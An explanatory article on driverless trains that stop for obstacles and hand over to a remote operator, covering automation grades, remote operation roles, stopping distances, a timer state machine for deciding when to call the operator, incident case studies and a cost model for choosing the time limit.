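# Automated trains that hand over to a remote operator when an obstacle stays on the track

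## Automated trains and the people who back them up

A driverless train can stop for an obstacle on its own, but it usually needs a person to get it moving again. For example, an empty train may be running from its depot to the first station of the day at 40 km/h, with nobody in the cab, when its front sensors detect an object on the rails. A computer on board works out the braking distance, sounds the horn and brakes, and the train stops short of the object. It then waits, since the object may be a deer that will walk off. If the object is still there after a set time, called the time limit, the train calls a remote operator in a control centre. The operator looks at the pictures from the front camera and decides whether the train should go on, wait longer, or creep forward under remote control, or whether somebody has to go out and clear the line. This transfer of a decision, or of the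 driving itself, from the automation to a person is called a handoff.

German engineers have developed most of this, apart from the wait. *AutomatedTrain* (2025), from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the programme to digitise Germany's railways, describes a research project that set out to equip two prototype trains for trips between depots and stations. After any automatic braking, the train sends the control centre its position and an account of what happened. The control centre then decides on the next step, and the train does not restart by itself. The stated reason is that, with current technology, a human assessment gets operations going again faster and more reliably. AutomatedTrain therefore has no waiting period. Waiting for a deer to leave would gain little, because the train would still need a person's permission to move. A wait is useful on a train that can establish that the track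 is clear and then restart unaided.

### Driving, protection and the grades of automation

These trains use two separate systems. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. It controls traction and brakes and stops the train at the right place, using timetable data received from the trackside. Train protection is a safety system that intervenes if the train goes too fast or too far. A common form on European main lines is the European Train Control System (ETCS), which gives each train permission to run as far as a certain point, called the end of authority, and brakes the train if it would overrun that point.

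Train protection systems such as ETCS keep trains apart but do not detect obstacles on the track, so ETCS will not stop a train from hitting a fallen tree within its movement authority. AutomatedTrain's engineers did not require the object detection to handle other trains, because ETCS already keeps them away. For emergency braking at obstacles, the onboard computer bypasses ETCS and sends the command directly to the vehicle's control system, which shortens the reaction time and makes approval easier.

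Railways grade automation by how much of the work staff still do. The scale comes from EN 62290-1, a standard for metros and other urban lines (Slovenian edition, SIST 2014), and main-line railways have since adopted it. The version below follows *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a study of rail cybersecurity.

| Grade of automation | Who drives | Who watches the track | Staff on the train |
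|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, without train protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, under train protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | ATO | Driver | Driver, in the cab |
| GoA3 | ATO | Automation | Attendant, no driver |
| GoA4 | ATO | Automation | None needed |

Definitions vary slightly at the bottom of the scale. *Automatic Train Operation*, an ertms.be page on European train control, defines GoA1 as manual driving in which the ATO equipment may advise the driver.

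For obstacles, the step from GoA2 to GoA3 matters most. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Automatic Train Operation*, the driver at GoA2 only observes the route and steps in when something looks wrong. Above that grade, nobody sits at the front window. But drivers may watch the track less than the scale implies. In *Automation in Railway* (2024), Anja Naumann and Birte Thomas-Friedrich, who work on human factors at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), cite eye-tracking research in which drivers running under ETCS kept their eyes on the display and only glanced at the track a few times.

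GoA4 is well established on metros. Cities in Europe, Asia, Australia, Canada, South America and the Middle East run trains unattended, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026). The United States lags, with a line in Honolulu and plans in Washington and Los Angeles. These metros mostly run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, so few obstacles reach the rails. Open lines have footpaths, livestock, trees and level crossings along them, and driverless running on these lines is still mostly on trial in late 2026.

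Trials have made some progress. Siemens announces in *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that its prototype has run driverless from depot to station, detecting obstacles and reacting to them. The press release does not give the number of stops or of false alarms (stops for something that was not an obstacle), and the project covered only trips without passengers or level crossings. Europe's Rail (2024), the EU's rail research partnership, reports successful tests of two remote-driving set-ups, in situations that included reacting to an obstacle. Regular service is further off. Copenhagen has ordered 226 GoA4 trains for its suburban network and aims for full driverless running in 2033, according to RailwayNews' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026). In a funding call on CORDIS, its research portal, the EU asks for obstacle detection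 and remote driving at prototype level by 2028. Naumann and Dreßler of DLR, in *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, expect GoA4 on main lines to begin with short trips, such as from a siding to the first station.

### What remains when the cab is empty

A driver can see, hear, feel the train's motion, make a telephone call, and climb down to look. Cameras and other sensors more or less replace the driver's sight, but the other senses have had less attention. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) sets out first requirements for a system that would detect when a train runs over something, which a driver may hear or feel but nobody would notice in an empty cab. Europe's Rail's *D5.4* (2023) contains 47 use cases for remote driving. The partners' first list of scenarios included any situation in which the driver relies on sound or the feeling of acceleration.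 Their final list mentions neither, although a remote operator who monitors a train does receive sound along with the video.

A dispatcher who phones a train expects an answer, and some alerts go out to trains based on their location. In *D12.1*, a later report for the same partnership, Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026) require that a responsible operator always answers, and they consider it unacceptable to take the driver off the train without that guarantee. The Dutch shunting trials they review did not meet this requirement because nobody had redirected the safety calls to the remote desk. This was one reason a second driver still had to ride on the train.

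Some of the work still has to be done by hand. AutomatedTrain runs the brake test and most other departure checks by itself, but people still test safety-critical controls. Coupling also requires staff on site until it is automated. At GoA3, the attendant can walk through the train to inspect a jammed door. At GoA4, if the remote operator cannot solve the problem remotely, a technician has to travel to the train, which Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn can cause considerable delay.

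Somebody also has to judge whether it is safe to continue after an unplanned stop. A driver could lean out of the window or walk forward to check, but a remote operator has to rely on what the cameras and microphones transmit.

### Supervision, assistance and driving from a distance

"Remote control" covers three rather different jobs. What separates them is who decides and who moves the train.

In remote supervision, the automation makes the decisions and drives the train while a person watches. Europe's Rail distinguishes between observing a train, which carries no responsibility for it, and monitoring it. A person monitoring a train must acknowledge its requests for help and can also sound the horn or apply the brakes. In remote assistance, when the automation cannot resolve a situation, the operator answers a question or approves an action, and the automation continues driving. In remote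 driving, the operator controls traction and brakes directly over a data link.

Suppose a branch is on the track. An operator who sees on the camera that it lies clear of the rails and presses a button to release the train is assisting, while one who takes hold of the brake lever and moves the train past at walking pace is driving.

Researchers on road vehicles have worked out the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving more fully. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) bases it on responsibility. In remote assistance, the vehicle's own system keeps the driving task and receives help only when an event requires it. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) bases the distinction on who carries out the movement, and treats continuous monitoring as a required part of remote driving. It also cautions that the operator's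 workplace doesn't show which of the two is happening. For example, an operator at a desk with a brake lever and six screens may only press "approve".

The rail concepts make less use of assistance. In Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich's concept, the operator receives a request to take over, assesses the scene on video, drives the train out of the situation manually and then returns it to automatic running. That is a lot of intervention when the obstacle may only be a deer. Remote driving also requires more staff, because in Funke and colleagues' concept one supervisor watches several trains, while a remote driver controls only one.

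Remote driving depends on the data link for as long as the train moves, so Funke and colleagues want the emergency brake to come on automatically if the link fails. ETCS has to supervise the train throughout, including during the handover. One person may well do all these jobs in a single shift. Europe's Rail defines each role by its task, so a supervisor who takes control of a train becomes a remote driver.

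### Why stopping is safe, and why it settles nothing

On a railway, stopping is nearly always the safe response. A stationary train cannot run into anything, and train protection keeps the next train from running into it, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane has no such protection. Designers rely heavily on this, so trains often brake when a data link is lost or a malfunction is unexplained. There are exceptions, such as a burning train in a tunnel, which should keep going if it can, but an object on the rails is not normally one of them.

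The difficulty begins once the train has stopped, because it cannot steer around an obstacle as a car can. It can change track only at a set of points, which the signaller controls and which may be kilometres behind it. The train can wait for the obstacle to leave, wait for people to remove it, carry on if it is harmless, or go back. All but the first of these options require a human decision.

Meanwhile the train blocks the line. Other trains queue behind it, and passengers who lose patience may force the doors and climb down. Europe's Rail gives the blocked line as the basic reason for having a remote driver, because with no driver in the cab, somebody else has to resolve situations that would otherwise leave the train stuck.

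### Calls that cannot wait and calls that can

Waiting does not normally help when a train stops because of a failure in the ATO, the obstacle sensors, the onboard ETCS equipment or the trackside signalling. Europe's Rail lists all of these failures as reasons to call in a remote driver, who then runs the train in degraded mode, with reduced functions or at reduced speed. A train that may have struck someone should also call a remote driver immediately, whether or not the track ahead is clear.

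A transient obstacle, such as a deer, a walker taking a short cut or a plastic sheet in the wind, leaves the track without help. A persistent obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a car stuck on a crossing, stays until someone acts. When the train stops, the automation may be unable to distinguish between the two. AutomatedTrain's detection system does not classify objects and responds to everything on the track in the same way, partly because current standards keep machine learning out of its safety functions. A train with this kind of system treats an obstacle as persistent if it is still on the track when the time limit runs out, and then calls the remote operator.

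In Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich's concept, a door malfunction and animals on the track both lead to the same request for the operator to take over. The door will most likely still be faulty when the operator answers, but the animals may have gone. Using the same request for both is simple, and probably the right choice with a handful of trains. With a large fleet, however, an operator would spend part of every shift opening video feeds of empty track.

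Some calls do not fit neatly into either sort. Spray or low sun can blind a sensor for half a minute, a fault that clears by itself. A person on the track may walk off, or may be hurt, in which case waiting is a mistake. Europe's Rail's *D5.2* (2025), which covers obstacles met by trains running at GoA3 and GoA4, separates accidents with injury or death from wandering livestock and objects, and defines a chain of reactions for each case. A train that waits can still report its stop to the control centre immediately, as AutomatedTrain does, and ask for a decision only once the time limit has passed.

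## Stopping for an obstacle and judging that it has persisted

European railways have described in some detail how a driverless train should react to an obstacle, up to the moment it stops. Their description is a use case, a scripted sequence of events and reactions that engineers later turn into requirements. The use case, "React to obstacle" (UC5.2-0019), appears in *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (Thiyagarajan, Le Maguet and colleagues, 2023) and is one of 21 that a group of railways and suppliers developed from 59 candidates. The aim is to match what a human driver would do, so that automated trains fit into existing operations with as little change as possible. The use case does not specify how long the train should wait before it calls a person, and a timer for this wait is harder to design than it looks.

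### From detection to standstill

When the use case begins, the train is moving and its perception system (the sensors and the software that interprets their data) has already classified something ahead as an obstacle. Most things the sensors detect are only objects. A car is an object if it is waiting at a closed level crossing or is on a road beside the line. It is a potential obstacle if it is close to the rails where there is no road, and an obstacle if it is standing on the rails. The perception system therefore needs the locations of roads and crossings to tell these cases apart.

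The reaction then runs as follows:

1. The onboard computer determines whether the obstacle is alive or has a person in control of it. If so, the train sounds its horn.
2. If the obstacle is a human, or a vehicle that may contain one, the computer predicts where the train would hit it. It then sends train protection an obstacle end of authority, which is a temporary end of authority short of that point. It repeats the prediction until the train has stopped or has passed the point. If the train hits a person, the computer requests an emergency stop and an accident procedure begins.
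3. For any other obstacle, the computer decides whether to react at all. If no reaction is necessary, it drops the obstacle from its list and the train carries on.
4. If a reaction is necessary, the computer estimates how serious a collision would be. To avoid a serious one, it sends an obstacle end of authority, as it would for a human. For a minor one, the railway may allow the train to continue at under 50 km/h and run into the obstacle. The train then checks its sensors and stops if they are no longer fit for the journey.
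5. Once the train has stopped, it informs the operations control centre of its position and the reason for the stop.

Much of this depends on recognising what the obstacle is, which Thiyagarajan and colleagues call a complex technical problem. The software may misclassify a crouching person as an animal or a box. An animal's size gives some indication of the damage it would do, but a small stone or piece of metal can derail a train. Thiyagarajan and colleagues suggest that the train react cautiously by default to anything above a certain size.

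Recognition also takes time. ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023) reports that in tests with a shunting locomotive, the sensors detected people at around 300 m but recognised them as people only at around 250 m. At 30 km/h, the locomotive covers the difference in about six seconds. During that time, the computer has detected something on the track but hasn't identified it, and the safe assumption is that it's a person.

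### How far ahead the train needs to see

An obstacle end of authority only helps if the train can stop in front of it. The stopping distance is the distance that the train covers before the brakes act, plus the distance that it covers while braking:

d = vt + v²/2a

In this formula, v is the speed in metres per second, t is the reaction time in seconds, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) made this calculation in *Results of automatically stabling a train* for the passenger train in a Dutch field trial, using a reaction time of 1 s and a deceleration of 1.1 m/s². The computers in the chain take a little over 0.4 s of the reaction time, and the rest is a rough allowance for the camera, the data network and the brakes. From 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), the train travels 5.6 m before the brakes act and another 14 m while braking, or about 20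 m in total.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time until standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m | 6 s |
| 34 km/h | 50 m | 10 s |
| 40 km/h | 68 m | 11 s |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | 21 s |

The stereo camera on this train consistently detected a person (a mannequin in a reflective vest) at up to 50 m in daylight and good visibility. Braakman and colleagues conclude that the system covers speeds up to 34 km/h, but at that speed the train would stop only as it reached the person. The trial required the train to stop at least 15 m short of an obstacle. That leaves 35 m for stopping, which limits the speed to about 28 km/h under the formula. The calculation also assumes full braking and a stationary obstacle. If slippery rails halved the deceleration, the train would need about 90 m to stop from 34 km/h.

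A train travelling at 40 km/h, the limit in stations on the test route, could not have stopped in time for a person first detected 50 m away. Braakman and colleagues point out that trains near a stopping point are usually braking already, and suggest looking at a limit of 30 km/h for the rest of the route. Better sensors would help more, since the 300 m detection range in ProRail's tests on straight track would let the Dutch passenger train stop from almost 90 km/h.

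Stopping distances are much longer on main lines. At 160 km/h, the same formula gives about 940 m, and heavy freight trains brake less sharply than passenger trains. In *Use cases for obstacle detection and track intrusion detection systems*, Hyde, Ulianov and colleagues describe a system meant to detect obstacles up to 2,000 m ahead. It combines sensors on the train with others at the trackside and in the air, because sensors on a train cannot detect obstacles round a bend.

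The gap in front of a stopped train also affects whether the train can detect that the obstacle has left. With a gap of 15 m, the obstacle stays in view until it leaves. If the train stops right on top of the obstacle, the obstacle may be below the sensors' field of view, for example under the coupler, and so disappear from the data while it is still on the track.

### The release rule and the missing time limit

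In the use case, once the train has stopped, the onboard computer may automatically remove the obstacle end of authority if the obstacle has disappeared. Otherwise, the incident manager, who deals with disruptions to the service, can confirm that the train may go. In either case, ETCS then requests a new permission to move. If the obstacle is still there, "the track must be closed until recovery".

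The rule sets no time limit. The train reports every stop to the control centre, whether the cause is a deer or a fallen tree. The sequence ends there, with no waiting step and no later request for a decision if the obstacle stays. Thiyagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact parameters need further work.

Two related use cases in the same document also set no limit on how long to wait. When animals wander onto the line, the train may restart as soon as the perception system reports the track free, however long that takes. When a train cannot identify which of the tracks ahead is its own, it stops and reports the problem. If it does not recover within some unspecified time, the trackside system decides whether to send a driver or activate a remote driver.

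Later documents cover related requirements but give no time limit. *ATO GoA3/4 Specifications review documentation* (Bruzzo, Freda Albanese and colleagues, 2023) lists what the onboard automation needs from other systems. One item requires train protection to supervise or clear an obstacle end of authority whenever the onboard computer requests it, but sets no time for either. According to *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025), operational processes fall outside the scope of the system specification, and the onboard computer's specific reactions to dangerous situations are among the topics that still need clarifying. A time limit is probably an operational matter that each railway would have to settle for itself, so it may never appear in the specification.

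The Dutch trial did build in a delay, but its purpose was to keep the train from moving off too early. After detecting an obstacle, the onboard computer kept an obstacle end of authority in force "for some time". Braakman and colleagues give no figure for this hold time.

### A timer with six states

The instruction "Wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to clear, then call the operator" is incomplete. The 60 seconds might start when the sensors first detect the obstacle or when the train stops, and the count might restart or continue if the obstacle vanishes for two seconds. Funke (2026), in *ATO Onboard and Remote Supervision & Control strict formal model*, warns that the current specifications for ETCS and ATO are written as ordinary text, which leaves room for interpretation. A freight demonstration in Switzerland revealed gaps in one of these specifications, and later versions have closed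 only some of them. The problem grows when several suppliers build parts of the same train. Two suppliers who read the same sentence differently would produce trains that call the operator at different times. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) provides for tests of whether parts from different suppliers are interchangeable.

A state machine removes the ambiguity. Bruzzo and colleagues define a state machine as a model that is in exactly one state at any time and changes state in response to particular inputs. The example below, which does not come from any published specification, has six states: clear, braking, waiting, called, under human control, and released.

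The automation also needs two clocks. The wait clock measures how long an obstacle has kept the train standing, and the train calls the operator when this clock reaches the time limit. The standstill clock measures the total time the train has stood at this place, whatever the sensors report, and it has a higher limit, called the cap. The hold time is how long the track must appear free before the automation accepts that the obstacle has gone.

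| Change of state | Trigger | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear → braking | The perception system reports an obstacle | Both stay at zero |
| Braking → clear | The track appears free for the full hold time | Both stay at zero |
| Braking → waiting | The train stops | The wait clock starts from zero; the standstill clock starts, or resumes after an earlier stop here |
| Clear → waiting | An obstacle blocks a standing train that is due to leave | Both start |
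| Waiting → released | The track appears free for the full hold time | The wait clock resets; the standstill clock runs on |
| Waiting → called | Either clock reaches its limit | The call latches: it stays open until a person closes it |
| Called → under human control | The operator accepts the call | Both pause |
| Under human control → released | The operator lets the train go | Both reset, but a further stop here triggers a call at once |
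| Released → waiting | An obstacle appears before the train has moved | The wait clock starts again from zero; the standstill clock runs on |
| Released → braking | An obstacle appears after the train has moved | The standstill clock, which paused when the train moved, keeps its reading |
| Released → clear | The train passes the place where it stopped | Both reset |

The clocks start once the train has stopped because braking time varies with speed, and a faster approach is no reason to expect the deer to leave sooner. If a 60-second limit ran from the first detection, a train that braked from 34 km/h would wait about 50 seconds at the obstacle, and one that braked from 80 km/h would wait under 40.

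Thiyagarajan and colleagues note that a train that is already standing does not need to brake, but that the automation must prevent it from departing while the obstacle is there. The clocks should start only when the train is due to leave. Otherwise, a cleaner working in front of a parked train would trigger a call to the control centre.

An empty track and a failed camera both produce no detections, so the system has to tell missing data apart from a clear track. In the Dutch trial, the perception system reported a failure after a single processing cycle without new sensor data or a detection result, and the train then braked and remained stopped until the system recovered. The hold time should likewise stop counting while the sensors are down, because the system can't confirm that the track is clear. The wait clock should keep running, because a train without working sensors needs help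 just as much as one that has stopped for a tree.

Whether the call should latch is debatable, but latching is safer. When an obstacle outlasts the limit and then vanishes, the sensors may well be wrong, and if the train could withdraw its call, a faulty detector could repeatedly make and withdraw calls without anyone checking the video. The drawback of latching is extra work for the operator. If a deer stands on the track for 61 seconds and then walks off, the operator opens a video feed of an empty track, and the train stands there until the operator has dealt with the call. The train can still add a note that the track now appears free, which should make the operator's decision quicker.

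Bruzzo and colleagues list a requirement for train protection to apply the brakes if it loses its connection to the onboard computer. The train then stops safely, but a timer on the train may fail along with the computer, in which case no call goes out to the remote operator. The control centre could guard against this with its own timer, which would start whenever a train makes an unscheduled stop.

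### When the detection flickers

The stereo camera in the Dutch trial delivers ten images a second, and the software searches each one for obstacles. Suppose it finds a fallen branch in 99% of the images and the misses are independent. Over 60 seconds it examines 600 images, and the chance of finding the branch in all of them is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.2%. Even with this detection rate, a timer that reset to zero after every miss would almost never reach 60 seconds.

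Real systems smooth out isolated misses. Braakman and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where an object should appear next and combines the prediction with what the camera finds. The filter bridges short gaps in detection and removes objects that appear for only a moment. Longer gaps are harder to handle. In ProRail's tests, low sun made obstacles difficult to detect, and overhanging grass blocked the view of some sensors. Grass moves in the wind, so an obstacle behind it may go in and out of view for as long as the wind blows.

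The trace below shows how this affects a timer. The time limit is only 10 seconds and the hold time 3 seconds, so that every second fits in the table. The train has just stopped in front of a branch, which the detector repeatedly picks up for three seconds and then loses for one. The naive timer resets to zero whenever the detector loses the branch.

| Second | Detector | Naive timer | Timer with hold time |
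|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Branch | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Branch | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Branch | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Branch | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Branch | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Branch | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | Nothing | 0 | 7 |
| 8 | Branch | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | Branch | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | Branch | 2 | 10: call |

The naive timer never reaches 3 seconds, so the train could stand there indefinitely without calling the remote operator. It doesn't drive off either. Each time the branch disappears, the onboard computer lifts the restriction and ETCS requests a new permission to move, but the branch returns before the permission arrives, so the train always seems from the data to be about to leave.

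With the hold time, the automation continues to treat the branch as present during a one-second gap, so the wait clock keeps running and the call still goes out at second 10.

The hold time fails when gaps in detection last longer than it does. Suppose the detector sees the branch for six seconds and then loses it for four. The hold time runs out at second 9, when the wait clock is one second short of the limit, and the clock resets. At second 10 the branch reappears. If a new permission to move takes two seconds to arrive, the train has not moved, and the wait clock starts again from zero. The same thing happens at second 19 and would keep happening. Gaps in detection don't reset the standstill clock, so with a cap of 20 seconds, it triggers the call at second 20.

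A longer hold time would also have dealt with these gaps, but whenever a deer walks away, the train has to wait out the full hold time before it can move. The hold time also counts toward the time limit, because the wait clock keeps running. With a limit of 60 seconds and a hold time of 10, the obstacle has to leave within 50 seconds to avoid a call. If the hold time were as long as the limit, every stop would end in a call.

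One alternative is to pause the wait clock whenever the detector reports nothing. If an animal leaves just before the limit, the train can then wait out the full hold time and go without calling the operator. However, the train calls later when the detector reports an obstacle only intermittently. In the table above, the wait clock would reach 10 at second 13 instead of second 10. That delay seems reasonable on a quiet branch line, but less so where other trains are waiting behind.

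An error in the hold time matters more than an error in the time limit, because too long a limit makes trains late, while too short a hold time may let a train move off towards a person whom the sensors have briefly lost. Foreste and Viacava start from a tolerable rate of one failure in ten million hours for a technical function whose failure could directly kill at least one person, and one in a billion hours where several people could die. They relax these figures only where fully independent safeguards exist. A train that has moved off too early may well detect the person again and brake, but this is hardly an independent safeguard, since it relies on the same sensors that have just lost them.

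### Sheep, people who come back, and false alarms

The wait clock should measure how long the track has been blocked, whether by one obstacle or several. The perception system in the Dutch trial gives every obstacle an identity number so that it can follow them separately. If a flock of sheep took ten minutes to cross and each animal spent 15 seconds on the track, a timer tied to these numbers would restart with each sheep and never reach a limit of 60 seconds. It would also restart whenever the software mistook one sheep for another. Braakman and colleagues avoid a similar problem with the end of authority. Their onboard computer continually recalculates it from whatever obstacles are present, so mistaking one obstacle for another does no harm.

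If sheep are still on the track after a minute, the train should call an operator, even if the animals will leave on their own, because staff in the control centre should know that the next train may meet them too. In the use case for wandering animals, the trackside system can warn other trains in the area, which may then slow down.

If a more serious obstacle replaces the first, such as a person after a deer, the time that has already passed should still count, and the stricter rule should apply from then on. If the railway wants an immediate call to the remote operator for a person on the track, the call should go out as soon as the software recognises one.

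People also step off the track and come back. In the Dutch trial, the train stopped for anyone on the track or within 0.5 metres of it, but only slowed down for anyone between 0.5 and 1.5 metres away. If the train has stopped for someone who then takes one step back from the rails, the stop becomes a speed restriction once the hold time has passed, and the train may begin to roll past. If the person then steps forward again, the train brakes again, but much closer to them.

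A wider boundary for release than for stopping would prevent most of this. The train would stop for a person within half a metre of the track but would not start again until they were more than a metre and a half away. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. The automation could also count the person's returns and call the operator at the second, without waiting for either clock. Somebody who keeps going back to the track in front of a train may be in distress, and is probably not just taking a short cut. On metros, where intruders usually come from a platform, trackside detectors can raise the alarm before any train is close enough to detect the person.

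The last case is a false alarm that doesn't clear by itself. In the Dutch trial, the perception system sometimes took a train on the next track for an obstacle when the line curved. Those trains were moving and soon passed, but without an operator, a train parked there overnight would block the line until morning, because the automatic part of the release rule applies only when the obstacle disappears. The timer works quite well here. When it reaches its limit, the system calls the operator, who sees on the camera that the track is free.

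After the operator releases the train, the detector still reports an obstacle, so the train will brake again at once unless the automation ignores this one detection. Ignoring it is risky because a real person might be standing in the same direction. The permission should therefore cover only one object at one place, for one passage at very low speed. According to the Dutch figures, a train at 5 km/h can stop within 3 m.

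When a parked train causes a false alarm, the next train will stop at the same place for the same reason. If ten trains come through before anyone moves the parked train, and each waits 60 seconds before calling an operator, the line loses ten minutes to waiting, plus the time operators take to answer. Once an operator has identified the false alarm, the control centre could send its location to the trains that follow. They would still stop there and call an operator to check the track, but they could skip the wait.

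## Choosing the time limit

The last section used 60 seconds only because it is a round number, and a railway needs a better reason for its choice. If the train calls an operator too early, the operator spends time watching deer that are about to leave. If it calls too late, a fallen tree blocks the line for longer than necessary, and in the worst case passengers start to climb out of the train.

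### What an early call costs

SkyTrain, the driverless metro in Vancouver, has operated with a time limit close to zero. When sensors at its stations detect anything on the track, approaching trains brake, and a staff member must check the platform before service resumes. According to McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review of two major breakdowns, most of these alarms were false. Birds and blown newspaper set off the optical sensors, and a drink can under a passing train could set off the pressure plates. After SkyTrain made the sensors more sensitive, alarms rose from at most 300 a month to about 450, and emergency braking more than doubled, to almost 275 times a month.

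Each alarm took between 3 minutes and more than 15 to clear, mostly because an attendant had to get to the platform. At those rates, 450 alarms take up between 22 and 112 hours a month. The review also warns that staff may have begun to respond more slowly because so many alarms were false. A short wait and a second check of the sensors would have cleared the alarms caused by the birds and the newspaper.

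A remote operator with a camera can answer faster than an attendant on foot, but each call still takes the operator's time, keeps the train waiting for an answer, and may leave less attention for the next call. These effects are worse when several trains call at once.

### What a late call costs

Waiting delays the passengers on the train and soon those on the trains behind it. The best-documented example of how serious the delays can become is from Lewisham in south-east London, where ice on the conductor rail, which supplies the trains with power, stopped a train on 2 March 2018. The timeline below is from *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

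| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:32 | The driver of a train leaving Lewisham station reports trouble drawing power |
| 17:37 | The next train stops at a signal just outside the station |
| 17:55 | Ten trains are now standing |
| 18:15 | The controller responsible for incidents learns of the problem |
| 18:31 | The driver of the second train reports that passengers need a toilet; the train has none |
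| 18:41 | A passenger opens a door and climbs down beside live conductor rails |
| 18:44 | The power goes off around the train |
| 21:36 | The power comes back on |
| 22:10 | Most of the trains are moving again |

More than 30 people climbed down from the second train, and others left at least two more trains. A train had passed on the next track two minutes before the first door opened. Nobody was seriously injured, but staff could not turn the power back on while people might be on the line, so passengers on the other trains spent hours in the cold and dark.

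The signallers could have ended the wait much earlier. An emergency rule allowed them to bring the second train into the platform behind the first once there was room, but they took more than an hour to decide to use it. RAIB attributes this partly to optimism bias. The first train needed to move only a short distance, and its driver's reports repeatedly suggested that it was about to. Meanwhile, the signalling manager mentioned the problem to the control centre three times, but never to anyone responsible for incidents.

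The signallers' instructions contained no criterion for deciding that a train was stuck. Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, defined a stranded train as one that staff did not expect to move within a reasonable time, with 10 to 15 minutes as a guide. But at Lewisham, staff expected the train to move at any moment, so it did not meet that definition. A fixed time limit does not depend on what staff expect, which is a good reason to have one even if its length is a guess.

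SkyTrain's driverless trains are a closer comparison than those at Lewisham, which had drivers and were delayed by ice. During both of SkyTrain's breakdowns in July 2014, passengers started to leave the trains without permission after about 30 minutes. It was over 20°C outside, and the older cars had no air conditioning. Once a door opens, the control centre has to cut the power to that section, which also stops the ventilation on every other train there. McNeil Management Services estimates that a delay of 5 to 10 minutes can turn into hours this way.

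Crowding and heat were also factors in other incidents. In July 2019, a train carrying 500 to 600 passengers was stranded in west London. Around 30 of them got out onto the live railway before a controlled evacuation began after an hour and a half, according to *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction*. In July 2026, a commuter train in California lost power and air conditioning. Workers escorted more than 100 passengers off, and some needed treatment for heat exhaustion, according to ABC7's *Over 100 passengers evacuate after Metrolink train stops due to mechanical issues* (2026).

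Most long stops end without anyone climbing out. Ellis's *Working on the best ways to deal with stranded trains* reports almost 1,500 stranded-train incidents in Britain between July 2024 and July 2025, counting passenger trains that stood for more than 30 minutes. Ellis lists an obstruction on the line as one of the causes. Transport Focus' *When trains become 'stranded'* (2024) counted 178 stranded trains in a 70-day sample. Passengers climbed out of six of them, all in the same incident.

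These cases set a rough upper bound on the time limit. The SkyTrain review recommends that staff be able to reach a stopped train in about 20 minutes. If passengers may start to leave after 30 minutes, only about 10 minutes remain for the time limit to run out and for the operator to answer, assess the scene and decide to send somebody. A limit of one or two minutes fits easily, but a limit of 10 minutes would use all of that time before anyone had looked at the camera.

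British guidance has allowed more time than this, recommending that staff have a plan within 60 minutes. *Improving the passenger experience when trains become ‘stranded’* (2024) describes that as too slow for a train without power, because its batteries may be flat by the time anyone carries out the plan. A revised version of the guidance took effect in March 2025, according to ORR, the British rail regulator.

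### Deriving the rule

Within that upper bound, the choice between 20 seconds and 200 is a matter of cost, and a short calculation is enough to find the best limit. It needs the following quantities:

- T is the time the obstacle would stay if nobody intervened, counted from the moment the train stops.
- τ (tau) is the time limit.
- c is the cost of one second of waiting.
- K is the cost of a call.
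- S(t) is the probability that the obstacle is still there after t seconds.

Waiting and calling the operator can both be measured in seconds of delay to one train. K = 100 then means that a call is as bad as keeping the train standing for 100 seconds. Anything the time limit doesn't affect can be left out. For example, a crew takes just as long to saw up a tree whether the train calls after 20 seconds or 200. The wait before the call still counts, because it delays the start of the sawing.

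The train waits until the obstacle leaves or the limit runs out, whichever comes first, and it calls only if the obstacle is still there at the limit. The average cost of a stop is therefore

C(τ) = c·E[min(T, τ)] + K·S(τ)

where E stands for the average over many stops. Suppose the train has waited until τ and the obstacle has not moved. Another second of waiting costs c. With some probability h(τ), the obstacle leaves during that second, and the train saves the cost of a call. Waiting pays as long as K·h(τ) is greater than c, so the train should call when

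h(τ) = c/K

The quantity h is the clearance rate, the chance per second that an obstacle which has stayed this long will now leave. Calculus gives the same result. The average wait E[min(T, τ)] is the area under S from 0 to τ, so it grows at the rate S(τ), while S itself falls at the rate h(τ)·S(τ). The derivative of the cost is then

C′(τ) = S(τ)·(c − K·h(τ))

which is zero where h equals c/K. This point is a minimum only if the clearance rate falls through c/K. If the rate were rising, the cost would be at its highest there, and the railway would do better to call at once or to wait for the obstacle to leave. The theory of queues weighs waiting in the same way. In *Customers' abandonment strategy in an M/G/1 queue* (2017), a customer sets the cost of another moment in line against the chance of being served in that moment, multiplied by the value of the service.

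If obstacles clear at a constant rate, the best time limit is either zero or infinite. Suppose every obstacle has a 5% chance of leaving in any given second, so the average stay is 20 seconds. After five minutes, the expected remaining wait is still 20 seconds. If waiting was better than calling the operator when the train first stopped, it still is, so the train should never call. If the average stay were 200 seconds and a call were as undesirable as 100 seconds of waiting, the train should call at once.

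In practice, an obstacle almost certainly becomes less likely to clear in the next minute the longer it has stayed on the track. Deer and walkers leave early, so an obstacle that is still there after two minutes is probably a tree. A time limit is useful because the length of the wait is evidence of what the obstacle is.

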